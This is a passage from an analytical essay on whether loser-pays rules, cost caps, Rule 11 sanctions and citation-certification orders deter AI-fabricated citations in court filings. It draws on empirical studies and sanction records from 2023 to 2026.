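Alaska has shifted fees since the nineteenth century, and its current rule, Rule 82, covers most civil cases. It shifts only part of the winner's costs. A plaintiff who wins money at trial receives an extra 20% of the first $25,000 of the award and 10% of the rest (Rennie 2012, *Rule 82 & Tort Reform*). A winner who receives no money, typically a defendant, gets 30% of its reasonable legal fees after a trial and 20% if the case ends without one.

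In the example with the $100,000 award, a plaintiff who won at trial would get another $12,500, and a defendant who won would get $15,000. The claim with a 40% chance of success and $30,000 in costs would be worth $6,000, so the plaintiff would still file it. The AI-drafted claim with a 5% chance would be worth −$9,625, so even this partial rule should deter it if it were sure to go to trial. But courts often dismiss weak claims early. If the defendant has spent only $5,000 by then, a 20% award would be $1,000, which would hardly deter someone with a small chance of winning $100,000.

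Alaska's loser-pays rule seems to matter little in practice. Di Pietro, Carns and Kelley (1995), in *Alaska's English Rule*, examined 737 state and 339 federal case files and interviewed 161 experienced lawyers and the Anchorage judges. They found that judges seldom awarded fees and that winners often failed to collect them. The rule did not often affect decisions to sue and had little effect on frivolous claims. In some cases it led to more filings, presumably because plaintiffs with strong claims hoped to recover their fees. It affected people of moderate means more than others.

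Alaska's courts worried that the state's loser-pays rule would deter people from suing. A man who lost a suit against his former employer over his dismissal had to pay $152,000 in fees. The state's supreme court upheld the award in 1992 but called its size "disturbing". It later changed the rule so that judges could adjust an award heavy enough to deter people in similar positions from going to court.

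Because the rule applied almost everywhere in the state, Di Pietro and colleagues had no Alaskan control group. Rennie instead compared Alaska's federal court with federal courts in districts that had similar populations, geography and laws, from 1997 to 2010. Alaska had fewer civil filings than the national average, but no fewer than the similar districts. This weakens one of Gryphon's arguments, that injury and other tort suits make up only 5% of civil matters in Alaska, half the national average. People in places like Alaska may sue less whether or not the loser pays.

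Rennie's comparison could have missed an effect, because federal courts apply Rule 82 mainly to claims under state law and cases under federal law may have diluted any change. But the two Alaskan studies used very different methods, and both found that the rule did little to reduce filings. The idea of expected payment implies a small effect, since the rule shifts only a fraction of the winner's fees and losers often don't pay even that.

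### A cap on what the loser owes

England moved in the other direction in October 2010, when it capped the amount a loser in its Intellectual Property Enterprise Court had to pay towards the winner's costs for the main trial at £50,000. The court had previously followed the ordinary English rule, which the High Court continued to apply to its own intellectual property cases. In *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation*, Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues (2021) examined more than 2,000 paper case files from the two courts, covering 2007 to 2013.

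The researchers expected the cap to matter most in patent cases, which cost more to fight than disputes over trademarks or copyright. The smaller court received 8 patent cases in 2010 and 25 in 2011. Patent cases in the High Court also nearly doubled, from 43 to 84, so the cap cannot have been the only cause. Another was a burst of litigation between technology companies such as Nokia. After allowing for the trend in the High Court over the whole period, Helmers and colleagues estimate that the cap raised patent filings in the smaller court by about 65%.

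The smaller court received only 89 patent cases in seven years, so different decisions by a few companies could have changed this estimate considerably. The court also introduced other reforms in the same period, including a £500,000 limit on damages, although the average patent claim there was worth less than half that. Whether small or large companies appear to have driven the increase depends on which cases the researchers used for comparison. However, the lawyers and companies they interviewed regarded the cap on recoverable costs as the main reason for the increase.

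A cap won't necessarily lead to more suits, even in theory. It reduces what plaintiffs owe if they lose, which encourages them to sue, but it also reduces what they recover if they win, and Helmers and colleagues show that either effect can be larger. In their model, when a cap leads to more suits, plaintiffs should settle more often and win less often. Small companies won less often after the change. They also settled more often, but the increase was statistically significant only when the researchers left out cases filed in 2013, many of which might still have been open.

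The cap rarely limited what the loser paid. In the few patent cases where the researchers could see the award, the loser paid £37,000 on average, and the cap took effect in only two. If the cap did bring in new cases, it may have done so by ruling out a disastrous bill rather than by lowering the typical one. People deciding whether to sue seem to care about the worst case, which the filing formula leaves out.

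Even a fairly low cap on what the loser owes could deter the weakest AI-drafted claims. Suppose the loser owes at most $10,000 of the winner's costs, and the plaintiff again spends $1,000. A claim with a 5% chance of success has an expected value of −$5,450, so a plaintiff who expects to pay if they lose has no financial reason to file it. A claim with a 40% chance has an expected value of $33,400, compared with $9,400 if the loser must pay the defendant's full $50,000. The cap also reduces the plaintiff's maximum loss from $51,000 to $11,000. No court has tested such a cap on AI-drafted claims, and the calculation leaves out plaintiffs who cannot pay $10,000.

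### Do people take more care?

Cost shifting is also supposed to make people more careful before anything goes wrong. Gryphon argues that a loser-pays rule would do this by giving businesses more reason to obey the law. Massenot, Maraki and Thöni (2021), in *Litigation Spending and Care under the English and American Rules*, tested the idea in a laboratory. One participant, the defendant, could pay for precautions that made harm to another participant, the plaintiff, less likely. If harm occurred anyway, the two went to court, where each could spend money to improve their chance of winning.

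Under the English rule, both sides spent more in court, and defendants took more care beforehand. The prospect of an expensive court fight seems to have made defendants more willing to pay for precautions. But when the two sides could settle out of court, the extra care disappeared, even though those who went to court spent even more than before. The English rule did not change how often people settled.

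Real litigants can nearly always settle, so the version with settlement is more realistic, and it gives little reason to expect defendants to take more care under a loser-pays rule. The defendants in the experiment resemble a company deciding how thoroughly to test a customer-service chatbot before anyone complains about it. They are less like a lawyer checking a brief, who is already in the middle of a lawsuit. A laboratory game is also a rough guide to the behavior of firms that face large bills and have insurance.

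Another experiment casts doubt on the screening effect. *Legal Fees, Cost-Shifting Rules and Litigation* (2021) reports that the English rule led to more frivolous suits when lawyers worked for a share of the winnings. American plaintiffs in injury cases often pay their lawyers this way. The finding matters less for people who draft their own complaints with a chatbot, since they have no lawyer to pay.

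### A winning brief with invented citations

A loser-pays rule would be a poor way to charge for fake citations even if it worked perfectly against weak claims, because a side that uses fake citations and still wins owes nothing for them.

Suppose a fabrication costs the opponent $5,000, close to the bill in *Fang*, and doesn't affect who wins. Under a loser-pays rule, a side with an 80% chance of winning would pay that amount one time in five, or $1,000 on average. A side with a 40% chance would pay $3,000 on average. Both amounts are below the threshold in the earlier worked example, where a firm needed to expect to pay about $3,333 per faulty brief before a $150 check was worth its cost. The rule therefore gives the sides with the best cases the least reason to check, although their fake citations waste as much of other people's time as anyone else's. It also doesn't repay the court for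 its own hours.

A loser-pays rule adds to the cost of an error that affects the result. With the original costs, a fake citation that lowers a plaintiff's chance of winning by five percentage points costs that plaintiff $5,000 on average under the American rule and $9,000 under the English rule. But a plaintiff who stood to lose $5,000 already had a good reason to check. The rule adds least when an error wastes other people's time without changing the outcome, which is also when the filer has the least interest of their own in preventing it.

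The English rule also makes people pay when they made no mistake. Di Pietro and colleagues explain that losing is enough to justify a fee award, without proof of fault or bad faith. Someone who checks every citation but loses a close case still owes the winner's ordinary fees.

The losing party also may not be the one who used the AI. If Avianca had won under the English rule, Roberto Mata would have had to pay its legal costs, including the cost of searching for *Varghese*. Rule 11 instead applies to the lawyer who signed the brief.

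## What Rule 11 sanctions did to court filings

Rule 11 dates from 1938, but from 1983 to 1993 a much tougher version required judges to sanction any violation they found, usually with an order to pay the opponent's legal fees. This version is the closest precedent for a strict rule on AI-generated citations because payment depended on a defective filing, not on who won. While it was in force, researchers studied it by searching thousands of court files and surveying judges and lawyers.

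### Three versions of the rule

Under the original rule, a lawyer's signature certified that there was "good ground to support" a document, and the lawyer faced discipline only for a wilful violation. Judges hardly ever used the rule. According to Kritzer and Zemans's *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, someone requested sanctions in 19 reported cases between 1938 and 1976, and judges imposed them in three.

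According to the official notes to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the 1983 revision was meant to make judges less reluctant to impose sanctions. It introduced a duty of reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a bad argument could now violate the rule by failing to look into it. It also required judges to punish violations, which had previously been optional. Between 1983 and 1989, trial judges imposed sanctions in 379 reported cases. Reported cases are a poor guide to everything that happens in court, but the increase after the revision is too large to dismiss. Kritzer and Zemans add that the drafters set out to reduce frivolous filings before anyone had checked whether they were common.

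The New York City Bar Association (2023) describes the 1983 version of Rule 11 as so unworkable that the committee responsible for the rule was considering changes by 1989. The committee worried, among other things, that lawyers had little reason to drop a position once they knew it was wrong. Signing the paper was already a violation, so withdrawing it would not prevent a sanction and might look like a confession. To address this, the 1993 revision, which is still the basis of the rule, added a *safe harbor*, a period in which a filer can withdraw or correct a paper without penalty.

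| | Before 1983 | 1983 to 1993 | Since 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's duty | Have good grounds, as far as the lawyer knows | Make a reasonable inquiry into facts and law | Make the same inquiry, and stop arguing a point that has lost its support |
| Judge's response to a violation | May discipline a wilful violator | Must impose a sanction | May impose a sanction |
| Protection for withdrawn papers | None | None | 21 days after the opponent serves a motion for sanctions |
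| Payment of the opponent's fees | Not mentioned | Allowed, and the usual sanction | Allowed on the opponent's motion, if deterrence requires it |

The last two changes make the current rule a weak tool for recovering losses. An opponent who spends ten hours checking false citations and then serves a motion cannot recover anything for those hours under Rule 11 if the filer withdraws the paper in time. A judge who acts without a motion need not offer a safe harbor, but any money then goes to the court, as the fine in *Mata* did.

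### How often judges ordered payment

The most detailed court records from the strict period come from the Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991). The Center, which is the federal courts' own research agency, searched the dockets of 55,328 civil cases filed in five districts from 1987 to 1990. Adding up its figures for the five districts gives these totals:

| | Number |
|---|---|
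| Civil cases | 55,328 |
| Cases in which Rule 11 came up | 980 |
| Requests for sanctions, including those judges raised themselves | 1,264 |
| Rulings on those requests | 769 |
| Rulings that imposed a sanction | 205 |
| Sanctions that included the opponent's fees | 169 |

Many of the cases were still open, so the Center estimated that Rule 11 would eventually come up in 2% to 3% of them. Judges granted about 27% of the requests they ruled on. The median fee award was lowest in eastern Michigan, at $1,000, and highest in the District of Columbia, at $3,776. The largest award was $50,000, and the average was about $4,000 where the files listed an amount. The awards therefore came to roughly $12 for every case filed in the five districts, or about $30 at today's prices.

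These figures do not show how many groundless papers escaped a sanction, but the Center also surveyed all 751 federal trial judges, and 564 responded. The median judge recalled issuing slightly fewer than two sanctions orders in the past year, and most judges estimated that they had seen ten or fewer groundless papers in that time. So about one in five papers that judges recognized as groundless may have led to a sanction. In the earlier worked example, a $150 check was worth its cost only if the firm had at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay the full loss. By this very rough estimate, fee awards alone would not have justified the check, even under a mandatory rule.

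Requiring judges to sanction violations has less effect than it seems to, because judges who dislike sanctions can decline to find a violation. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in 57% of rulings and another in none. Their cases may have differed, but lawyers could not easily have predicted what sanctions a given filing would bring.

### Did lawyers become more careful?

Most judges thought the rule had helped a little. About 53% rated it moderately or very effective at deterring groundless factual claims in complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Only 29% said the same about groundless denials in defendants' answers. When the Federal Judicial Center asked about ways to control groundless litigation, 23% of judges called Rule 11 very effective, compared with 51% for prompt rulings on motions to dismiss. A quick dismissal limits how much time the other side can lose, although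 it doesn't repay anyone.

Judges see only what lawyers file. To learn what lawyers did beforehand, Kritzer, Zemans and their colleague Lawrence Marshall surveyed lawyers with federal cases in 11 districts in the spring of 1991. Of the 4,496 they contacted, 3,358 replied. Kritzer and Zemans report the answers of 2,421 who worked mainly in one of those districts:

| In the past 12 months, the lawyer had | Share |
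|---|---|
| Worked on a case in which a judge imposed Rule 11 sanctions | 7.7% |
| Worked on a case in which someone formally proposed sanctions but the judge imposed none | 23.3% |
| Worked on a case in which someone raised Rule 11 in court without a formal request | 23.6% |
| Worked on a case in which lawyers raised Rule 11 only outside court | 34.3% |
| Changed course because of Rule 11, although nobody had mentioned it | 29.7% |
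| Declined a case, or advised a client to settle or not to sue, mainly because of Rule 11 | 18.3% |

The 7.7% includes lawyers whose opponents were sanctioned, so the share who were sanctioned themselves must be smaller. Nearly four times as many lawyers as that 7.7% said they had changed their conduct, so counting sanctions misses most of the rule's effect. An average of $12 per case can hardly explain so much caution. Lawyers may have overestimated the risk, or cared more about their reputations than about the money.

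Supporters of the strict rule can read the 29.7% as evidence that it made lawyers stop and think, as its drafters intended, because the survey question covered extra research. But it also covered dropping a claim and filing in a state court to avoid the federal rule. Someone who moved a groundless suit to a state court would have counted as having changed course, although the suit still cost the other side money.

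The 18.3% figure is also hard for critics to use, because any rule against groundless suits should make lawyers turn some clients away. Only one of the four responses the question asked about was advising a client against a lawsuit that the lawyer thought "had some merit". At most 18.3% of lawyers had done that in the past year, and the true share could be much lower. However, a lawyer who filed a suit but left out a sound claim would be counted among those who changed course.

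The pattern of who declined cases supports the critics more than the overall percentage does. Lawyers who specialized in representing civil rights plaintiffs had about three times the odds of declining a case because of Rule 11 as lawyers who represented both sides and had no major specialty. This figure is calculated from the paper's regression results and holds firm size, experience and location constant. Lawyers alone or in very small firms had about 70% higher odds of doing so than those in mid-sized firms. Perhaps these lawyers saw more weak cases, but a small firm would also have more trouble paying a large award.

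In districts where more lawyers had worked on a case with sanctions, more lawyers had also changed their behavior. But the share who declined cases was almost unrelated to how common sanctions were. It was 29.2% in northern Mississippi, where sanctions were about average, and 13.3% in central California, where they were more common. Eleven districts are too few to settle the matter, but lawyers' fear of the rule seems to have been only weakly related to the actual risk of sanctions.

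### Plaintiffs and civil rights cases

The burden of the rule fell mostly on plaintiffs. In the five districts, 59% of the requests for sanctions and 75% of the sanctions targeted plaintiffs or their lawyers. In every district, judges were more likely to grant a request against a plaintiff than against a defendant, although the difference in eastern Michigan was not statistically significant. Plaintiffs have to set out facts and legal theories in a complaint, while a defendant's answer can consist largely of denials, so a plaintiff gives an opponent more to attack. This may explain the imbalance without any bias by judges.

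Requests for sanctions were also more common in civil rights cases than in most others. The Federal Judicial Center estimated that they would arise in 3.6% to 6.9% of civil rights cases, depending on the district, and in 2.4% to 3.5% of contract cases. But once someone made a request, judges did not treat represented civil rights plaintiffs more harshly. In the five districts, judges imposed sanctions in 7% to 26% of rulings on such plaintiffs or their lawyers, compared with 22% to 33% of all other rulings.

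Thomas Willging, a researcher at the Center, read the files of every civil rights case with a sanction and found none in which a judge had punished a good-faith argument for changing the law. The sanctioned lawyers had typically ignored or not known of decisions that went against them. In one Arizona case, a judge ordered a man and his lawyer to pay $6,000 for suing over a police search without doing enough legal research. The judge later canceled the lawyer's part of the award to avoid discouraging other civil rights lawyers.

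These findings are evidence against the charge that judges often punished reasonable civil rights claims, but they don't measure how many such claims lawyers never filed. The Center also counted 69 published decisions from 1984 to 1989 in which appeals courts reversed a sanction. In about 13 of them, the court held that the sanctioned claim or defense was actually sound. Published appeals are not typical cases, but a lawyer who read them would have learned that even a sound argument could lead to a sanction.

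Only 5% of judges thought Rule 11 had held back the development of the law, but judges are poorly placed to know because they never see the arguments lawyers were afraid to make.

### The cost of arguing about sanctions

A request for sanctions starts a second dispute within the original case, and lawyers call such disputes *satellite litigation*. The drafters of the 1983 version of Rule 11 foresaw them and told judges to keep them short. In the five districts, opponents filed papers against 65% to 74% of the requests. The share of requests that got a hearing ranged from about 10% in the District of Columbia to 48% in eastern Michigan. Judges wrote more than 800 pages of opinions on Rule 11, but the average opinion devoted only one or two pages to it.

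The Center called the burden on judges "modest, but not insignificant", and 72% of the judges who gave an opinion thought the rule's benefits were worth the time. The Center did not measure what the disputes cost lawyers and their clients. Fee awards moved roughly $680,000 between the parties, and about 1,110 of the requests were no longer pending when the Center collected its data. If the two sides together spent just over $600 on each of those requests, or about four hours of work at $150 an hour, they spent as much on arguing about sanctions as the awards transferred.

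An award only moves money from one side to the other, but the hours spent arguing over it are lost. Those hours were worth spending only if the rule prevented enough bad filings. Many requests for sanctions probably did nothing to prevent them. In the Federal Judicial Center's *Rule 11 Final Report to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, 38% of judges said that half or more of the requests were groundless. Half the judges said that a request usually increased hostility between the lawyers, and 20% said it usually made settlement harder, while 11% said it usually made settlement easier.

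*Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court* (Hess, 1992) found similar problems in a smaller federal court. Records of 6,841 civil cases in eastern Washington contained 110 requests for sanctions, of which 17% succeeded. Most requests targeted complaints or motions, and the motions targeted most often were themselves motions for sanctions. Sanctions disputes declined until 1988 but rose sharply in 1989 and 1990, although some commentators had expected them to decline once lawyers got used to the rule.

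### After the rule softened

If mandatory sanctions had been deterring many groundless papers, such papers should have become more common after the 1993 revision. The Center surveyed judges about this twice. *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Shapard, Cort and colleagues, 1995) covered judges and lawyers who had worked under both versions of the rule. *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views* (Rauma and Willging, 2005) used answers from 278 of the 400 judges surveyed. The table compares these surveys with the Center's earlier one. For 2005 it includes only judges appointed before 1992, because later appointees had little or no experience of the strict rule and answered a different question.

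| Judges' view of the problem of groundless litigation | After the 1983 change (asked around 1990) | After the 1993 change (asked in 1995) | After the 1993 change (asked for the 2005 report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than before | 41% | 14% | 25% |
| About the same | 43% | 68% | 48% |
| Larger than before | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| Never a problem | 8% | 3% | 9% |
| Can't say | Not counted | 6% | 11% |

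Many judges thought the problem had shrunk when the rule became stricter, but few thought it had grown when the rule was relaxed. Lawyers may have kept habits they formed under the strict rule. They still had to make a reasonable inquiry after 1993, and a judge could still punish them for failing to. Or mandatory sanctions may never have had much effect, and judges in 1990 may have credited Rule 11 with improvements that had other causes.

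Another question in the same surveys complicates both explanations. The share of judges who called groundless litigation at least a moderate problem was about 25% around 1990, 40% in 1995 and 15% in 2005. The rise by 1995 might mean that the softer rule let in more bad filings for a time. But Shapard and colleagues asked fewer than 150 judges and left out recent appointees, who tend to see less of a problem. Most of the judges they asked also said the level of groundless litigation had not changed.

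The revision seems to have reduced disputes about sanctions. Among judges appointed before 1992, 45% told Rauma and Willging that the safe harbor had led to less Rule 11 activity, and only 5% said it had led to more. Lawyers may have withdrawn challenged papers before anyone went to the judge. Opponents may also have stopped requesting sanctions because they no longer expected to receive any money.

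In 2004, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made sanctions mandatory again, abolished the safe harbor and required payment of the opponent's fees, but the Senate did not vote on it. In the 2005 survey, 87% of judges preferred the existing rule, 5% the 1983 version and 4% the bill. Judges' satisfaction is weak evidence that a rule works, since 80% had also wanted to keep the 1983 version while it was in force. But judges who had used both versions preferred the existing rule almost as strongly as other judges did.

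In 1995, 66% of judges surveyed thought Rule 11 sanctions should compensate the injured side as well as deter, and 55% still thought so in 2005. But 84% of the judges in the 2005 survey opposed making fee awards mandatory. Judges apparently wanted to be able to order compensation without having to do it every time.

### What nobody measured

No study compared the quality of random samples of filings from before and after either change. That would have required reading thousands of old briefs and deciding which rested on a reasonable inquiry. Researchers instead collected opinions, memories and counts of sanctions, all of which are hard to interpret. Sanctions might become rarer, for example, because lawyers are more careful or because judges are more lenient.

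The evidence fits a modest version of both readings. Nearly a third of lawyers changed what they did in a single year, and some of that change was probably better research. Some lawyers also turned away clients, especially in civil rights cases, and at least a few of those clients probably had good claims. We don't know which effect was larger. The claim that mandatory sanctions greatly reduced groundless filings is the hardest to defend, because judges noticed so little change when sanctions became discretionary.

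Fake citations should cause fewer of these problems than weak arguments did. It is usually easy to settle whether a case exists, while lawyers can argue at length over whether a reading of the law was reasonable. Lawyers can also avoid citing nonexistent cases by looking them up, without turning away clients. But AI-assisted filings also commonly cite real cases for points they don't support. Disputes over those citations are closer to the disputes of the 1980s, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a decision means.

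The precedent is least informative about people without lawyers. All three surveys of judges excluded cases with self-represented plaintiffs, and the 1991 survey went only to lawyers. The court files do contain some sanctions against self-represented people, not all of them monetary. Judges in Arizona responded to ten prisoner filings by requiring an extra certification with the prisoners' later papers.

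## What sanctions for AI-fabricated citations have done since 2023

Since 2023, judges have used the current, softer version of Rule 11, along with their other powers, against people who file AI-fabricated citations. Decisions about such filings have multiplied, the largest penalties have grown, and several judges have concluded that small fines don't deter. They may be right, but the number of decisions is poor evidence for it, because that number depends on how often courts notice fabrications and write about them as well as on how often people file them.

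### The count by year

Damien Charlotin's database is the fullest public record. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them from American courts. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells legal data, uses the database's downloadable file to count the American decisions that involve lawyers. With the company's separate figure for 2023, the record is:

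| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

The yearly figures look sound. They add up to 586, and Vaquill AI found 587 such entries in a file with one undated row. In February 2026, a federal appeals court took a count of 239 lawyer cases from the database, close to the table's 225 for 2023 to 2025. Another 885 American entries involve people without lawyers.

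Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the worldwide total had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November. Charlotin told Robert that this is not many, all things considered.

Many entries in Charlotin's database are not sanctions, because it includes decisions that discuss AI use more than in passing and find or imply that someone relied on fabricated material. Of 50 consecutive entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026, 18 record a warning, and only 4 record a monetary sanction or an order to pay costs.

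### Larger penalties at the top

The most severe penalties have grown since the $5,000 fine in *Mata*. These examples come from Vaquill AI's list of 19 American matters:

| Decision | Date | What the court imposed |
|---|---|---|
| *Gauthier v. Goodyear* | November 2024 | $2,000 fine and a class on AI |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | July 2025 | Public reprimands, removal from the case and referral to the state bar |
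| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | September 2025 | $10,000 fine |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025, with fees set in March 2026 | $110,204, including $94,704 for the opponents' fees |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | March 2026 | $15,000 fine for each of two lawyers, plus the opponents' fees on appeal and double costs |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | June 2026 | Fines of $1,000 to $3,500, and two-year bans from the court for two lawyers |

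Courts elsewhere have also become stricter. In November 2026, a lawyer lost the right to represent anyone before the European Court of Human Rights for two years. The court's *Romanian Lawyer Barred for Two Years from Representing Applicants* (2026) explains that a quick look at its case-law database would have exposed many of the errors. The lawyer had not made this easy check, despite more than three years of publicity about fake citations.

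The trend is less consistent than the table suggests. As early as November 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer who had cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT and then blamed an intern. Small fines also remain common. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal court in Delaware recently imposed $3,000 sanctions. The median of all the dollar figures Vaquill AI found for American lawyers is also $3,000, so the typical payment is still lower than the fine in *Mata*.

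The database records a dollar penalty in only 158 of its 587 entries. Those 158 penalties would have to average about $12,400, roughly four times their median, to bring the average for all 587 entries up to the $3,333 that made checking worthwhile in the earlier worked example. A few very large awards could raise the average that much, but it seems unlikely. The calculation also leaves out every fabrication that no court noticed. Besides the dollar penalties, 116 entries record a professional sanction, and other lawyers presumably lost clients.

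Some of the large penalties also punish what lawyers did after someone found the errors. The lawyers in *Whiting* refused to answer the court's questions and called its order void. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. A lawyer who reads these decisions learns to confess quickly, which saves other people time, but may also conclude that filing an unchecked brief will bring only a fairly small penalty if they apologize promptly.

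### Judges who gave up on small fines

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a partner at a firm defending a lawsuit in Alabama used ChatGPT without verifying the results, and two other lawyers signed the papers. Five citations in two motions were defective. The court said that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough of a deterrent, so it removed all three lawyers from the case instead of fining them.

The appeals court in *Whiting* kept fines but made them larger. It found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in three related appeals, and wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate." In February 2025, a federal court in Indiana had similarly said that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct" (quoted in Liu and colleagues).

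*Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case in Colorado, seems to be direct evidence for this view. In July 2025, the court fined two defense lawyers $3,000 each, one of them jointly with his firm, over a filing with nearly thirty defective citations. In May 2026, it fined the lead lawyer and the firm another $5,000 because a later brief attributed a trial court's decision to the federal appeals court. The judge pointed out that the lawyer had already been sanctioned for "this exact type of error."

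The first fine did not make the lawyer careful enough to avoid a second sanction, but it may have made the lawyer much more careful. The court described one error in the second brief, compared with nearly thirty in the first, and the case cited was real. The judge doubted that the new error was purely human but did not need to decide whether it was.

Judges also see a skewed sample, because every lawyer who appears before them over a fake citation is one whom earlier fines failed to deter. Judges have no reason to mention any lawyers who check their briefs because of those fines. In *Whiting*, one lawyer had received a public censure in 2017 for lack of candor, and a trial court had suspended the other for five years for lying to it. People with such records may be unusually hard to deter, so we can learn little from them about how an ordinary lawyer responds to a fine.

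### Why the count can rise while filers improve

The number of decisions about fabrications is roughly the product of three things: the number of filings that contain AI text, the share of those with a fabrication, and the share of fabrications that a court notices and writes about. Sanctions are supposed to reduce the second of these. Suppose AI use grows tenfold while the error rate halves and detection doubles:

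| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with AI text | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with a fabrication | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with a fabrication | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that lead to a decision | 10% | 20% |
| Decisions | 20 | 200 |

Decisions rise tenfold even though each filing is half as likely to contain a fabrication, so anyone who saw only the decisions would conclude that sanctions had failed. The error rate is the better measure of whether filers take care. Judges would still be right to feel overwhelmed, because the number of faulty filings, which better measures the loss to others, has risen fivefold.

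Growth on this scale is realistic. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 1% of federal complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. In state courts, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that AI-assisted drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar share for the county and San Francisco combined, excluding debt collection.

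The Stanford researchers also found that one detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. They therefore calibrated their estimates with filings from Charlotin's database, where AI use is nearly certain, and filings from before ChatGPT. Their result is more reliable than a detector's raw output, but any figure for AI use in court remains approximate.

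AI use probably cannot explain the whole increase. Shah and Levy's share grew about fivefold between 2024 and early 2026, while decisions involving lawyers grew about 26-fold. Complaints are an imperfect guide to lawyers' briefs, but the gap is large. One likely reason is that Charlotin only started the database in April 2025, so he had to look for decisions from 2023 and 2024 after the fact, whereas people now send him new ones. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), a separate analysis of court opinions, found a sevenfold increase during 2025, which is still steep but only half the increase in the database's lawyer cases from 2024 to 2025.

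Detection has probably improved too, because judges now expect lawyers to catch each other's fabrications. *Is this Citation on Point?* notes that the opponents in *Noland* received no money, partly because they had not alerted the court. Currier (2026) reproduces an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for missing fake citations in the other side's papers. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes another court, which encouraged more diligence because of the risk that such errors "will persist undetected."

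Checking for false citations has also become cheaper, and lawyers who find them sometimes get paid. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking citations against court records. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

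The chance of being caught may also differ between firms. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 cases involving lawyers, who were overwhelmingly from solo or small firms. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Small firms may check less or use cheaper tools, but large firms may also be better at correcting an error before a judge writes about it. The database alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

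### Did fabrications decline in 2026?

More recently, the number of new cases has fallen. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If that is right, the count would have fallen even without sanctions.

Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions come to light. The database had about 712 decisions on 29 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so about a quarter of the pre-2026 decisions were still missing on that date. Another 86 decisions, an increase of 23%, would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the first. There had already been almost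 eight weeks to add decisions from the third quarter by the time of Robert's article, so it may not gain that many.

Courts also issue their decisions long after the filings at issue. In the Oregon appeal *Doiban*, the opponents pointed out fabricated citations in April 2025, and the court imposed a fine in March 2026. The brief in the Delaware case dated from the previous year. Many of the decisions from the summer of 2026 must therefore concern papers that lawyers filed before *Whiting*, so the penalties in that case can't have contributed much to the decline.

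Judges may also have become less inclined to write about fabrications now that they are familiar, and some filers may have replaced invented cases with real ones that don't support their argument, which are harder to spot. The count is therefore weak evidence of whether sanctions work, whether it rises or falls. It should become somewhat more informative as AI use levels off. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, so use in that group, at least, can hardly spread further.

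### Rules that make filers certify their citations

Some courts have tried to prevent fabrications by requiring a statement with each filing. A *disclosure rule* requires filers to say whether they used AI, and a *verification rule* requires them to state that they checked their citations. Many orders combine the two. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued one of the earliest orders, and Judge Broderick in New York requires disclosure from everyone, including people without lawyers (Yeary, 2026).

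Courts disagree about whether such rules are useful. The federal court for western North Carolina adopted a certification requirement for all its judges. A magistrate judge in Illinois withdrew his own AI order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule but decided existing rules were enough.

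Some states have adopted or proposed rules that require filers to check their citations. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in 2026 so that filers must verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited," as quoted by UNC Law Library. Demir describes similar proposals in Texas and from the State Bar of California.

A certificate adds little to what lawyers can expect to pay, because they already vouch for a reasonable inquiry when they sign. It can change their incentives if it makes a violation easier to prove or leads to a larger penalty. It may also serve as a reminder at filing, which could matter more for people without lawyers, since some don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

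The rules also have drawbacks. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* objects that some orders are vague and that others cover software that doesn't produce the final text and isn't prone to inventing cases. It adds that such orders may intrude on lawyers' confidential work and discourage the use of tools that could make legal help cheaper. Most of these objections apply to disclosure requirements. A rule that requires only accurate citations does not need to define AI.

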